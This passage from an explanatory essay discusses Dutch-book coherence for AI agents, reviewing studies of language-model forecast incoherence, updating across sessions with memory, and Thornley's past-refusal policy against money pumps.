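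Perrier and Bennett also give practical reasons to expect incoherence. A model can contradict the record it has just read. The software may retrieve the wrong notes, a small change of wording may change the answer, and any one item may have less influence as the context fills up. They suspect these problems come with versatility, because a system rigid enough to be fully consistent would adapt less well to new tasks.

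They consider the objection that only performance matters, whatever the system is like underneath. They reply that unstable identity can have serious consequences in complex, high-stakes work, but accept that the size of the problem is largely an empirical question. For exploitation, the objection seems right. A bettor profits from incoherent answers, and a stateless program could make its answers coherent by rereading a complete record of its trades before each new one. If memory is only more context, Goldstein's point about a single conversation extends to many sessions, as long as the relevant answers are in the prompt and the model uses them.

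### Fourteen questions about a stock

Andrews and Sarkar measured the effect of putting related questions in one prompt. Their September 2026 study covers 100 stock-days (two stocks on each of 50 trading dates between August and December 2025). For each stock-day, a model saw the stock's previous 60 daily returns, scaled to a standard deviation of one, but not the stock's name. It then estimated the probability that the next day's scaled return would fall in a given range.

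The boundaries −1, 0 and 1 divide the possible returns into four ranges. Combining these in every possible way, excluding the impossible and certain events, gives 14 events. In the basic version of the experiment, each question went to a separate session with no access to the other questions or answers. The experiment used fifteen models and 365,100 elicitations, of which 345,500 went to GPT-OSS-120B, an openly available model from OpenAI.

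For each set of 14 answers, Andrews and Sarkar calculated Andrews's measure, the largest guaranteed profit per dollar staked:

Profit = max over b of [ min over j of Σᵢ bᵢ (Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ) ], with Σᵢ |bᵢ| ≤ 1

Here pᵢ is the model's probability for event i, which serves as the price of a $1 ticket, and bᵢ is the bettor's stake on that event, which is negative for a bet against it. Mᵢⱼ is 1 if event i happens in outcome j and 0 if it doesn't. For any set of stakes, the inner part finds the worst outcome for the bettor. The outer part picks the stakes that make this worst outcome as good as possible. This is a linear program, which standard software can solve exactly.

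The result also equals the size of the smallest adjustment that would make the answers coherent, measured by the largest change to any single answer. A profit of 0.002 means that the answers can be made coherent without changing any of them by more than 0.2 percentage points.

In one particularly incoherent case, the model gave a probability of 0.4000 to a return between −1 and 0, 0.3833 to a return between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 to a return between −1 and 1. The first two should add up to the third, but they come to only 0.7833. A bettor who buys a third of a ticket on each of the narrower ranges and sells a third of a ticket on the wider one makes about 1.1 cents whatever the return turns out to be. The three answers equal 24/60, 23/60 and 49/60. Since the model had 60 past returns to look at, it probably counted how many fell in each range and was off by two somewhere.

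GPT-OSS-120B's average was much smaller, at 0.002067, about a fifth of a cent per dollar staked. The guaranteed profit was at least a tenth of a cent on 48 of the 100 stock-days and at least a cent on six. Rounding can't explain these profits, because the models gave four decimal places, and rounding to that precision allows a profit of at most 0.005 cents. The other models did worse. Mistral Small 3.2 had the highest average, 0.1994, which means a bettor could take almost 20 cents per dollar from it, compared with 13 cents in Goldstein's invented casino.

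The models differed far less in accuracy. Andrews and Sarkar measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0), so lower is better. Scores ranged only from 0.1966 to 0.2157, while guaranteed profits differed by a factor of nearly 100. The more coherent models tended to be more accurate, but a company that chose between models on accuracy alone could easily miss a large difference in how exploitable they are.

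Random variation wasn't the main cause of the incoherence. When GPT-OSS-120B was asked each question five times, it gave the same answer every time on 95% of the questions, and averaging the five answers reduced the profit only modestly.

This also suggests that Goldstein's mechanism, in which different questions bring out different hypotheses, isn't the main cause of this model's incoherence. If each of three related answers had a probability above two thirds, the hypotheses that didn't support it would have less than a third of the total probability. At least one hypothesis would then have to support all three answers, so they would be coherent. GPT-OSS-120B almost always gives the same answer when asked the same question again, yet its answers are still incoherent. Its word probabilities probably violate Goldstein's first assumption, that they respect the logical relations between questions.

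### What helps and what hurts

Andrews and Sarkar then changed the prompt while asking GPT-OSS-120B about the same 14 events:

| Change to the prompt | Effect on guaranteed profit |
|---|---|
| All 14 events in one query | Fell almost to zero |
| Each event together with its opposite | Fell |
| Pairs of events with little logical relation | Rose |
| Counts of past returns in each range | Fell |
| Instructions to count the returns and then use judgment | Rose sharply |
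| The company's name | Rose slightly |
| The company's name and a news headline | Rose sharply |
| An irrelevant remark | Rose for most remarks, up to about tenfold |

The result for all 14 events is the best evidence here that sharing a context can make answers coherent. The remaining incoherence was about as large as rounding would produce. If the model was working from counts, this is probably because, with every question in view, it can count the returns in each of the four ranges once and add up the results for the other events. In separate sessions it has to count again for each question, and any mistake affects only some of the answers.

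But the benefit depends on which questions are asked together. Asking about an event and its opposite in one query made the answers more coherent, while pairing an event with a loosely related one made them less coherent than asking about each alone. Answers also became less coherent when the prompt included the returns of two stocks, even on questions about only one of them.

Questions that linked the two stocks, such as whether both would fall sharply, raised the profit by a further 0.0024. Part of this increase could have come from asking more questions, since a larger set can never be less exploitable than a smaller set it contains. Andrews and Sarkar therefore compared sets of equal size, and the sets with closer logical links were still more exploitable. A model therefore can gain more from seeing questions together when they are more closely linked.

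The irrelevant remarks came in a note from the person requesting the forecast. In one note the person mentioned having had coffee that morning, and in another that their phone battery was at 70%. The largest increases came from a note in which the person expressed optimism about the stock and one in which they said they knew nothing about forecasting but had a gut feeling that the probability was around 70%.

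A mention of 70% could cause incoherence by pulling every answer toward it. Suppose a model would otherwise give an event 0.30 and its opposite 0.70, and the mention moves each answer a tenth of the way to 0.70. The answers become 0.34 and 0.70, which add up to 1.04. A bettor who sells the model a $1 ticket on each outcome collects $1.04 and pays out $1. The profit is four cents on two dollars of stakes, or two cents per dollar, which is about ten times GPT-OSS-120B's usual average.

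### From one query to a memory

The single query is more favourable to coherence than anything an agent with persistent memory is likely to encounter. The model saw all 14 questions before answering any, answered them together, and received no new information in between. In Rabinowicz's terms, it decided jointly. An agent running a shop for a month gets its questions one at a time and doesn't know which are coming. When a related question arrives, it has only the part of its earlier notes that the software retrieves.

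A shop agent's memory might also hold a customer's hunch about prices, a news story and figures from an unrelated order. Material like this made GPT-OSS-120B less coherent. In the experiment, each remark accompanied all 14 questions, but a memory system may retrieve different notes for different questions, which could pull one answer toward 70% and the next toward 20%. However, a note with accurate counts of past returns would resemble the statistics that improved coherence. More memory could therefore make an agent more or less coherent, depending on what it stores and retrieves.

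It is also uncertain how far the results extend to other models, since Andrews and Sarkar varied the prompts only for GPT-OSS-120B. They chose it partly because it looked unusually coherent in early trials. A model like Mistral Small 3.2 might gain less from seeing the questions together, or more because it has more to correct. Andrews and Sarkar also caution that all the forecasts concerned stock returns.

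The same stock-days could be used to test the effect of memory directly. A model would receive the 14 questions one at a time, in random order, each in a new session. One group of runs would have no memory, a second would receive a complete record of the earlier questions and answers, and a third would receive only notes the model had written for itself. The returns and the forecast date would stay the same, so the model would get no new information about the stock that could justify revising its forecast.

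Another group would read notes of the same length about unrelated matters. This would separate the benefit of remembering earlier answers from the effect of having more to read. Researchers could also alter the record, such as by changing a stored answer from 0.40 to 0.30. If the model's later answers shifted to fit the false figure, the memory would be making them consistent. If they didn't shift, the model would be working out each answer without using its notes.

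Finally, the researchers could run the same questions in two different orders and look for Dutch books that combine answers from both runs. Memory might reduce the profit within each run almost to zero while leaving a large profit between runs, as in the two conversations that priced "A or B" at $70 and $30. The model would then act as a coherent agent within each run, but not across runs.

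## How beliefs carried across sessions can be exploited

An agent that works for weeks should change its probabilities as news arrives between sessions, which makes exploitation harder to recognise. Suppose a shop agent pays 70 cents for a ticket worth $1 if a parcel arrives by Friday. It then learns that a slow courier has the parcel and sells the ticket for 50 cents. It lost 20 cents because the news was bad, and would have gained if the news had been good. Its way of updating is exploitable only if a bookmaker can arrange trades that cost it money whatever the news turns out to be.

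### Today's probability and tomorrow's

Suppose a fair coin toss will decide which of two couriers carries the parcel. If the coin lands heads, the fast courier gets it, and the agent will put the chance of arrival by Friday at 0.9. If it lands tails, the slow courier gets it, and the agent will say 0.5. Its probability today should be the average of the two, weighted by the chance of each result, which is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.7. In general:

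P_today(Y) = Σ P_today(e) × P_after e(Y)

Here Y is the event in question, and the sum runs over each piece of evidence e the agent might receive. This is the martingale condition. A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value equals its present value, such as a gambler's money in a fair game. The agent can be sure that it will change its mind, as it is here, but it can't expect its probability for Y to rise on average.

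In 1984 the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed a stronger requirement, the reflection principle. The agent's probability for Y today, conditional on its giving Y a probability of 0.9 tomorrow, should be 0.9. Averaging over the probabilities it might give Y tomorrow yields the martingale condition.

An agent that updates by conditioning always meets the martingale condition. Conditioning means that when the agent learns e, its new probability for Y is its old probability for Y given e. But Reason, Shirvaikar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* that most predictive models in use don't update by exact conditioning, so they may not meet the martingale condition.

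### A Dutch book in three trades

Now suppose the agent puts the chance of arrival at 0.6 today, but will still move to 0.9 or 0.5 after the toss. David Lewis devised a diachronic Dutch book against such an agent, with bets both before and after it updates, and Paul Teller published it in 1973. The bookmaker first buys a $1 ticket on arrival from the agent for 60 cents and bets the agent 20 cents, at even odds, that the coin will land tails. After the toss, the bookmaker sells the ticket back at the agent's new price.

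| Bookmaker's trade | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Buys the ticket before the toss | −$0.60 | −$0.60 |
| Bets 20 cents on tails | −$0.20 | +$0.20 |
| Sells the ticket back after the toss | +$0.90 | +$0.50 |
| Total | +$0.10 | +$0.10 |

The agent considers each trade fair when it makes it, but it ends up with its ticket back and 10 cents less, whether or not the parcel arrives. As in Goldstein's casino, the bookmaker needs to know only the agent's prices, here including its prices after the toss. If the agent had started at 0.7, the bookmaker would have paid 10 cents more for the ticket and made nothing.

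An update rule can average 0.7 and still be exploitable. Suppose the agent mixed up the couriers and moved to 0.5 on heads and 0.9 on tails. A bookmaker could exploit it with the called-off bet from Lewis's argument, a ticket that pays $1 on arrival and is refunded if the coin lands tails. Today the agent will pay 90 cents for the ticket, since it thinks the fast courier, used on heads, would make arrival 90% likely. After heads, it will sell the ticket back for 50 cents. The bookmaker therefore makes 40 cents on heads and breaks even on tails. By also betting 20 cents on tails at even odds, the bookmaker makes 20 cents either way.

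Reason and colleagues show that the largest sure loss a bookmaker can impose through one update is D/(1 + D) of the agent's wealth. D is the total variation distance between today's prediction and the average of the predictions the agent expects to make later. This is the largest difference between any event's probabilities under the two. For the parcel, D is 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1, so the bound is 0.1/1.1, or about 9%.

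The bound assumes that the agent's money must always cover the most it could owe on tickets it has sold, without counting tickets it holds. An agent with $1.10 has just enough for the trades above. It loses 10 cents and finishes with $1.00, which covers the one-dollar ticket it sold. Since D is never more than 1, a single update can't cost an agent more than half its money. But if the same opportunity came up ten times and the bookmaker took the maximum each time, the agent would have about 39% of its money left.

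The book also doesn't show which of the agent's probabilities is wrong. The agent could raise today's estimate to 0.7, or keep 0.6 and plan to move to 0.8 or 0.4 instead. Either change would protect it, but only one might help it predict deliveries well.

Most agents will rarely meet a bookmaker who knows their update rule, so the effect of incoherence on ordinary decisions also matters. Reason and colleagues tested eight approximate statistical models, none of them a language model, on choosing which batch of data to collect next. They scored the batches with two formulas that always agree if the model is coherent. The formulas led to different choices in 26% to 80% of decisions, and their scores tended to differ more for more incoherent models. But the loss from a changed choice was uncorrelated with incoherence and depended mainly on the model's accuracy. Two models were about equally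 incoherent, but the loss from a disagreement was more than eight times as large for one as for the other.

A simpler experiment held a model's predictions fixed and changed only the formula used to choose data. With an incoherent formula, the model chose worse data than random selection would have, and with the coherent one it did nearly as well as exact updating. Incoherence can therefore lead to worse choices even when no bookmaker is there to exploit it. Still, a developer who saw such losses across many models would often reduce them more by making the predictions accurate than by making them agree with each other.

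### What persists between sessions

Lewis's bookmaker needs an agent that still holds Monday's bets on Tuesday and whose Tuesday price depends on what it learned in between. A stateless model by itself retains neither the open bets nor the evidence, but persistent memory can store both. The Monday and Tuesday prices then come from one rule for responding to news, and the bookmaker exploits that rule. The sure losses between separate sessions in the previous section required no news.

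A record of past trades is of limited help here. Suppose the coin lands heads, and the agent reads in its notes that it sold the ticket for 60 cents and won 20 cents on the toss. It calculates that buying the ticket back for 90 cents would leave it 10 cents down, so it refuses. But it still owes $1 if the parcel arrives, which it now thinks is 90% likely. Refusing therefore leaves its expected loss at 10 cents and only makes the outcome uncertain. To protect itself, the agent would have had to notice before the first trade that its price didn't fit the prices it would give later. Notes on how it responded to similar news in the past might help it do this.

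### Forgetting

An agent can sometimes foresee that its beliefs will change without evidence to justify the change. In 1991 the philosopher William Talbott gave the example of a man who has just eaten spaghetti and is certain of it. The man expects that in a year he will have forgotten the meal and will estimate the probability that he ate spaghetti that night from how often he eats it, which might be one night in ten. According to the reflection principle, on the supposition that he will give this a probability of 0.1 next year, he should give it 0.1 now. That can't be right, since he has only just eaten the spaghetti.

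A shop agent can also be exploited if someone deletes its notes every night. On Monday evening, it has read the courier's messages and puts the chance of arrival at 0.9. It knows that on Tuesday, without the messages, it will put the chance at 0.5. A bookmaker can sell it a ticket on Monday for 90 cents that pays $1 on arrival, then buy the ticket back on Tuesday for 50 cents. This guarantees the bookmaker a 40-cent profit without a side bet.

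Whether this agent violates the martingale condition depends on when one checks. On Monday morning, before the messages arrive, it assigns a probability of 0.5, and its expected probability for Tuesday is also 0.5, so it satisfies the condition. By that evening it violates the condition. Reason and colleagues accordingly define coherence relative to a particular history and a particular update.

Philosophers disagree about whether an agent that foresees its own forgetting is irrational. Van Fraassen defended reflection by comparing a judgment to a promise. Someone who says "I promise to come, but I probably won't" hasn't made a serious promise, and he thought that people who don't stand behind their own future judgments are in a similar position. The opposing argument is that the agent's probability fits its evidence on both Monday and Tuesday. It could avoid the sure loss by lowering its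 Monday estimate to 0.5, but only by ignoring the messages in front of it. This argument seems stronger, because the loss comes from the deleted notes and no better-supported belief on Monday evening would prevent it.

The agent could protect itself by keeping a note overnight, such as "the ticket is worth 90 cents, so don't sell it for less." The note keeps the conclusion but not the evidence for it. Memory systems often do something similar when they shorten long records.

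### What a summary leaves out

A summary that keeps a conclusion but drops its source can also lead an agent to count the same evidence twice. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 0.5 chance that a new drink will sell out, then reads a customer survey whose result is four times as likely if the drink will sell out as if it won't. By Bayes' rule, its odds go from 1:1 to 4:1, a probability of 0.8. Its notes record the 0.8 but not the survey. In the next session, the agent finds the survey in its inbox, takes it for new evidence and multiplies the odds by four again, to 16:1, a probability of about 0.94.

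A bookmaker who knows how the software writes its notes can buy a one-dollar ticket from the agent for 80 cents and sell it back the next day for 94, which costs the shop 14 cents. If the agent doesn't know how its notes leave things out, the bookmaker is better informed, so by Rabinowicz's standard the loss is weak evidence of irrationality.

Forgetting everything would have done no harm in this case, because the agent would have started again from 0.5, read the survey and arrived at 0.8. A useful note on a forecast would give the estimate, the evidence behind it and any bets that depend on it, so that a later session can tell whether a document is new. Outsiders can also plant false records, a separate danger discussed in the section on rivals and trading partners.

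### How models respond to new evidence

Researchers can test whether language models update coherently by giving them evidence in stages. Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions in Large Language Models*, did this with medical records from a standard diabetes dataset. They randomly split each patient's measurements, such as age, weight and blood glucose, into two groups. A model saw the first group and gave a one-letter answer to whether the patient would count as diabetic. The researchers took its initial estimate from the probabilities of the possible answers. The model then saw the remaining measurements in a second turn of the same conversation and answered again.

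The models also estimated how likely the new measurements would be if the patient had diabetes and if the patient didn't. Bayes' rule combines these figures with the initial estimate to give what the second estimate should be. Comparing this result with the model's actual second estimate tests the stronger requirement that the called-off bet enforces. The model's earlier answers imply a price for a bet on diabetes given the new measurements, and its answer after seeing them may imply a different price.

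All seven models departed widely from Bayes' rule. The average squared gap between the calculated probability and the one the model stated was 0.06 for Llama 3.1 8B, the most consistent, and between 0.11 and 0.25 for the rest. The square roots of these averages give a typical error of about 24 percentage points for Llama and 50 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, the least consistent. Squaring gives large gaps extra weight, and Pal and colleagues report a plain average difference of up to 30%.

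In six of the seven models, all except GPT-4o, the second estimate also predicted the actual diagnosis less well than the first, even though the model now had the whole record. In the same six, the probability given by Bayes' rule predicted the diagnosis better than the one the model stated. Some of the inconsistency could come from the question about measurements, since it is hard to say how common a particular combination of age, weight and glucose is among people with diabetes. But the answers to that question evidently contained useful information, which the models failed to combine with their first estimates.

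A one-letter answer leaves no room for reasoning, and GPT-4o and the Gemini 2.5 models are no longer recent. A later study, *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026), tested a stronger model, GPT-5, with high and with minimal reasoning, along with DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout. It used 200 cases for each of four medical tasks: heart disease, diabetes, fever in children, and crying in children.

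One of their checks is close to the martingale condition. A language model gave the probability that a patient had a condition, the probability of each possible value of some further detail about the patient, and the probability of the condition given each value. The overall probability of the condition should equal the average of its probabilities given each value, weighted by how likely each value is. The mismatch was usually much larger than for a conventional statistical model trained on the true frequencies, and no language model was consistently the best. The mismatch persisted with more reasoning and with a newer model.

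### Whether models act on the probabilities they state

A bookmaker profits from the prices at which an agent trades, so the agent's stated probabilities matter only if it acts on them. Pal and colleagues asked the same seven models about open questions on the forecasting site Metaculus that had opened after the models' training data ended. They then gave each model the market's probability and a limited budget, and told it to bet in line with its beliefs. The instructions also specified how much the model should value money, so they could calculate the best bet for any belief. Most models could bet correctly on simple cases such as a fair coin.

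On the real questions, when the instructions called for some caution about risk, most models' bets were further from the best bet than a bet of zero would have been. Sizing a bet is hard, but the models often picked the wrong side too. No model bet on the side its stated belief favoured more than 79% of the time, and the GPT models bet against their beliefs more often than not.

Seeing the market's probability could explain some of this, because the price is evidence. But a model that moved part of the way toward the market's figure would make a smaller bet on the same side, so this wouldn't explain a change of side. The bets also weren't random, since the side a model chose under one set of risk instructions had a correlation of around 85% to 90% with the side it chose under the other. The models seem to have bet according to something fairly stable that their stated probabilities didn't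 capture. A bookmaker who designed a Dutch book from those probabilities could find the model taking the wrong side of the bets, and would have to study its trades instead.

Yamin and colleagues found a closer match. They asked the model for the probability of a diagnosis in one context and for a decision in another, so neither answer could influence the other. The model could diagnose the condition, rule it out or decline to decide. If the stated probability sums up everything the model takes into account about the patient's condition, someone who knows that probability should learn nothing more about the patient from the decision.

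All 16 combinations of model and task failed this test, so the decisions contained information missing from the stated probabilities. The amount was often small. Adding the decision to the stated probability reduced the error in predicting the patient's true condition by an average of about 5% for GPT-5 with high reasoning and for DeepSeek R1, 6% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, and 15% for Llama 4 Scout. The decisions mostly moved in the right direction as the stated probability rose. The only clear exception was Llama on the fever task.

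The two studies set different standards and used different models and tasks. Pal and colleagues fixed the goal and compared each bet with the best one, while Yamin and colleagues allowed any goal that could explain the decisions, so a model with odd preferences could still pass their test. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) supports the more favourable result, finding that the probabilities models state are relatively good measures of the beliefs behind their actions, especially for highly capable models.

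A model that reliably acts on its beliefs can still be exploited. In Yamin and colleagues' tests, the models whose decisions best matched their stated probabilities weren't necessarily the ones whose probabilities averaged out correctly. If anything, an agent that reliably acts on incoherent probabilities is easier for a bookmaker to plan against.

### Rereading one's own answers

An agent with persistent memory will often read its own earlier judgments, which are not new evidence about the world. In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied a simple version of this. They had two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B, answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly, with all the previous answers in the context. Since the model drew those answers from its own probabilities, they shouldn't shift those probabilities on average.

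The average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. In 2024, Falck and colleagues had found similar violations of the martingale condition in artificial tasks such as generating random numbers, and concluded that language models are not Bayesian in general. Kim and colleagues think the problem with ordinary questions is mostly temporary. They suggest that once enough answers have accumulated, the model can infer from the list how uncertain it is. However, they note that a stable average is necessary for the martingale condition but doesn't prove that the model meets it.

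A settled belief can also be inaccurate. On a set of commonsense questions, Llama was right 78% of the time when it answered once in the ordinary way. When Kim and colleagues took its answer from a long run of repetitions, accuracy fell to 50%. Accuracy returned to 78% when they started the run with five answers the model had given independently. Starting with these answers also reduced the drift, as did fine-tuning the model so that its early predictions matched its later ones.

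This suggests that the first few entries in an agent's memory matter most. An agent that writes down one hasty forecast and later reads it back may drift from the forecast it would otherwise have made, whereas several independent forecasts would give it a more accurate picture of its own uncertainty. The experiment used small models and short answers, so this is a guess about larger agents.

### When the context fills up

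Most of what an agent reads comes from other people, and some of it is argument rather than fact. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models for their positions before and after a task that filled the context with text. In some tasks, a second model debated the first for ten rounds, or tried to persuade it, on moral dilemmas and on whether to answer risky requests. In others, the model read up to 80,000 words by or about political and historical figures, or did its own research on them, before answering questions about politics. The table shows how often the stated position changed.

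| Model | Debate | Persuasion | Reading | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 72.7% | 13.5% | 1.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9% | 27.2% | 18.4% | 10.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4% | 37.8% | 12.2% | 10.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4% | 24.4% | 6.7% | 5.3% |
| Grok 4 | not tested | not tested | 27.2% | 10.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | not tested | not tested | 13.0% | 9.5% |

Geng and colleagues found that the models' actions changed too, in tasks where choosing a tool or an option implied a position. After a debate, Claude Sonnet 4 switched sides in 40% of these tasks, more often than it changed its stated position. In longer persuasion tests on GPT-5 and Claude, stated positions changed early, while actions kept changing as the conversation went on.

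A change of position can be coherent, since a good argument should change a listener's mind. The martingale condition rules out only changes that the agent could have predicted. If a model knows it is about to read one side of a dispute, it should expect persuasive points and discount them. Geng and colleagues didn't ask the models how they expected their positions to change, so the results show that the positions are easy to move but not that a bookmaker could profit. Many of the questions were also moral or political, so bets on them could never be settled.

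Simple contradiction is a clearer case, because it contains almost no evidence. Pal and colleagues told models that their answers were wrong and recorded whether they changed them. They scored each model from +1, if it was more likely to keep the answers it was more confident in, to −1, if it was less likely to keep them. GPT-4o mini averaged 0.88 across four sets of questions. Llama averaged only 0.04 when they measured confidence by its word probabilities, and scored −0.89 on one set of factual questions, where it was more likely to abandon the answers it was surest of. Telling the models to keep the beliefs they were confident in and be flexible about the others generally helped a little.

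If an agent's prices behaved like this, a customer could buy a ticket, complain that the price was too low, and sell the ticket back once the agent had raised it. An agent with persistent memory might then record the complaint as a correction and quote the higher price to everyone. But the experiments on debate, reading and contradiction all took place within a single context. How much of the effect survives between sessions depends on what the agent saves in its notes. A summary might drop the complaint altogether, or it might keep the new price without recording that a customer's objection was the only reason for it.

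## Avoiding money pumps by remembering past choices

An agent's notes can stop some money pumps completely, though a careless note can spread a bad forecast from one session to the next. An agent that remembers which options it has turned down can avoid certain losses without changing its preferences. This is relevant to step 4 of the argument, the claim that agents respond to losses by unifying their preferences.

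### A pump for preferences with gaps

Suppose a shop agent is told to make a profit and to stock what the staff ask for, but has no fixed rate for trading one goal against the other. It holds a contract for crisps (A), which earn more. A broker has a contract for fruit (B), which more of the staff want. The agent prefers neither contract. A dollar off the price of the crisps wouldn't give it a preference, though a hundred dollars off would, so its preferences are incomplete. Philosophers call this a preferential gap.

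Let A− be the crisps contract with a dollar less in the till. The agent prefers A to A−, but it has no preference between A and B, or between B and A−. The broker offers to swap the crisps for the fruit at no charge. The agent has no preference against the swap and accepts. The broker then offers the crisps back for a dollar, and the agent has no preference against that either. If it accepts, it has paid a dollar for a contract it could have kept for free.

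Gustafsson calls this pump non-forcing because the agent's preferences permit each trade but don't require it. The agent might keep the fruit, leaving the broker with a different contract but no gain. The cola pump was forcing, since the agent preferred each swap to keeping what it had. But a broker can make a non-forcing pump work by repeating the offers. If an agent with no memory accepts such offers half the time, the broker needs two offers on average to move it to the fruit and two more to move it back, and so earns an average of one dollar per four offers.

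### A policy about past refusals

The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proposed a policy that stops this pump. The agent never chooses an option that it ranks strictly below one it has already turned down. When it swapped the crisps for the fruit, it turned down A. It ranks A− below A, so it refuses to buy the crisps back and keeps the fruit. This doesn't go against its preferences, because it has no preference between B and A−.

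Thornley argues that the policy never forces an agent to act against its preferences, provided that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, it knows which offers are coming, and it can predict its own later choices. Suppose the policy did force the agent to take an option Z over a better option Y, because Y is worse than an option X that it gave up earlier. By transitivity, Z is also worse than X. Every option the agent can now get is then worse than X, and an agent that looked ahead would have kept X.

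If refusing an offer always leaves the agent with what it already holds, the agent doesn't need to look ahead. Suppose its current contract is no worse than anything it has turned down, and a better offer arrives. The policy must allow the agent to accept, because if the offer were worse than something the agent had turned down, the current contract would be too, which contradicts the assumption. The new contract is then also no worse than anything the agent has turned down, so the same reasoning applies to the next offer. The agent can therefore accept every improvement, and it never ends up with something worse than an option it held or could have had.

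The cola agent, which prefers supplier A to B, B to C, and C to A, is a harder case. In the standard pump, it pays $1 to move from A to C, and the broker then offers B for another dollar. The agent prefers B to C, but the policy makes it refuse because it has already turned down A, which it prefers to B. It stops at C, where an agent with foresight would also have stopped.

The policy also protects the agent from the Upfront Money Pump, which foresight could not do. The broker asks for $1 to leave the agent with A, and the agent refuses. It then refuses B, because B is worse than A minus $1. It also refuses C, because C is worse than B, so it keeps A and pays nothing.

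This protection sometimes requires the cola agent to act against its preferences, which the agent with the gap doesn't have to do. At the last offer, the cola agent must refuse C even though it prefers C to A. The policy can also leave an agent with no permitted options. In the standard pump, after the agent has refused B, the broker might offer to return A for a dollar. Accepting would leave the agent with A minus a dollar, which is worse than the A it gave up earlier, and keeping C is worse than taking the B it has just refused. The policy rules out both, so the agent needs a further rule, such as keeping what it has when every option is forbidden.

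### Why the case for completeness ignores the past

Gustafsson assumes decision-tree separability throughout his main arguments, so an agent's choice should depend only on the options it can still reach. An agent that holds the fruit and is offered A− should therefore choose as if it had never owned the crisps.

His argument that preferences must be complete starts from the claim that it is irrational to end up with A− when one could have kept A for free. He also assumes that, if nothing is wrong with the agent's beliefs and preferences, a series of choices is irrational only if at least one of the choices is. Taking A− over the fruit can't be the mistake, because the agent has no preference between them and A no longer matters to the choice. So the mistake must be giving up the crisps. The rationality of a choice can't depend on what the agent does afterwards, so giving up the crisps is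 a mistake even if the agent then keeps the fruit. A rational agent with a gap must therefore refuse the swap.

Rabinowicz has questioned the assumption about series of choices. Suppose the agent is undecided between two rankings, one with fruit above both crisps contracts and one with fruit below both. Giving up the crisps makes sense on one ranking and buying them back on the other, but doing both makes sense on neither. Gustafsson replies that a ban on the whole series is useless unless it changes what the agent should do at some particular moment. Thornley's policy does this when the broker offers to sell the crisps back, and only separability rules out that change.

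Caution stops the simple pump but exposes the agent to another, which Gustafsson calls the Precaution Money Pump. The agent holds the crisps, and the broker makes up to four offers, moving to the next only if the agent refuses.

| Offer | Cautious agent | Agent with Thornley's policy |
|---|---|---|
| Pay $1 to keep the crisps and end the offers | Pays, because refusing could lead to paying $2 | Refuses, because it can go on to keep the crisps for free |
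| Pay $2 to keep the crisps and end the offers | Might pay, because refusing leads to the fruit | Refuses, because it turned down the same deal for $1 |
| Swap the crisps for the fruit | Accepts, because refusing could lead to the fruit minus $1 | May accept or refuse |
| Swap the crisps for the fruit and pay $1 | Might accept | Refuses, because it turned down the fruit for free |

The middle column is easiest to follow from the bottom up. The cautious agent can't be sure it would refuse the last offer, so it would take the fruit at the offer before. Knowing this, it might pay $2 at the second offer, since it can't rank the crisps minus $2 against the fruit. Refusing the first offer might therefore leave it with the crisps minus $2 and can't leave it with anything it prefers to the crisps minus $1, so it pays the dollar. The agent with the policy ends up with the crisps or the fruit and pays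 nothing.

### Whether a lost option can still give a reason

Thornley's policy is a form of resolute choice, which means sticking to an earlier plan or choice even when present preferences, taken alone, would favour or allow another option. Gustafsson distinguishes six versions and rejects them all. In one, the agent acts against its preferences, as the cola agent does. He considers this irrational because preferences are supposed to cover everything the agent cares about, so nothing else could outweigh them. In another, the agent revises its preferences when it adopts a plan. That would save it from the pump, but it would amount to admitting that something was wrong with the original preferences.

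An agent might also make itself unable to depart from its plan. Gustafsson replies that the original problem didn't include this option, and that taking it could leave the agent worse off than going without it. Other proposals give the agent a desire to be steadfast or to avoid being pumped. He thinks any such desire belongs among the agent's ordinary preferences and would be irrational. Once the free crisps are gone, they are a sunk cost, and the agent has no more reason to care about them than about money it has already spent.

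The economist Mark Machina offered an example in which the past does seem to matter. A mother has one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She doesn't mind which child gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than choose. Once the coin comes up for Abigail, the mother prefers to give her the treat, even though the two children are in the same position as before. Gustafsson answers that the mother cares about fairness, so "Abigail gets it fairly" is a different outcome from "Abigail gets it unfairly", and she needs to look only at outcomes she can still bring about. By the same reasoning, a shop agent that cares about honouring a promise to a customer may count breaking it as part of an outcome, but the crisps the agent gave up to the broker involved no promise.

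He calls the version closest to Thornley's policy the Conservative Approach. On this approach, an agent follows its plan as long as it doesn't prefer to deviate. He grants that this never requires acting against a preference, and that it would block his argument for completeness if rationality required it. But he can't see what would be wrong with deviating. In the Precaution Money Pump, the only reason not to plan on taking the fruit for a dollar was that the agent could have had it for free. By the last offer, the agent can no longer get the fruit for free, so that reason no longer applies.

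In forum comments addressed to Thornley, Gustafsson clarified that his objection applies even if such an agent remembers giving up A. He argued that this memory gives it no reason to reject A−, because nothing it can still choose is better than A−. He added that wanting to avoid the pump can't by itself justify the policy, since an agent can also avoid the pump by having complete preferences. He rejected any appeal to how people behave, because many people may be irrational. He also saw no reason why consequentialism, here the view that only the outcomes still within reach matter, should be less plausible for artificial agents than for others.

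### What an agent will do

Thornley's rejoinder distinguishes two uses of money pumps. Philosophers use them to argue that rationality requires complete preferences, while people worried about AI use them to predict that advanced systems will have complete preferences. An agent can follow a policy whether or not it has a reason to. The shop's software could compare every offer with a list of past refusals and block any that fail the comparison, just as it might block purchases above a spending limit. The check would work whether or not the lost crisps still gave anyone a reason to follow the policy.

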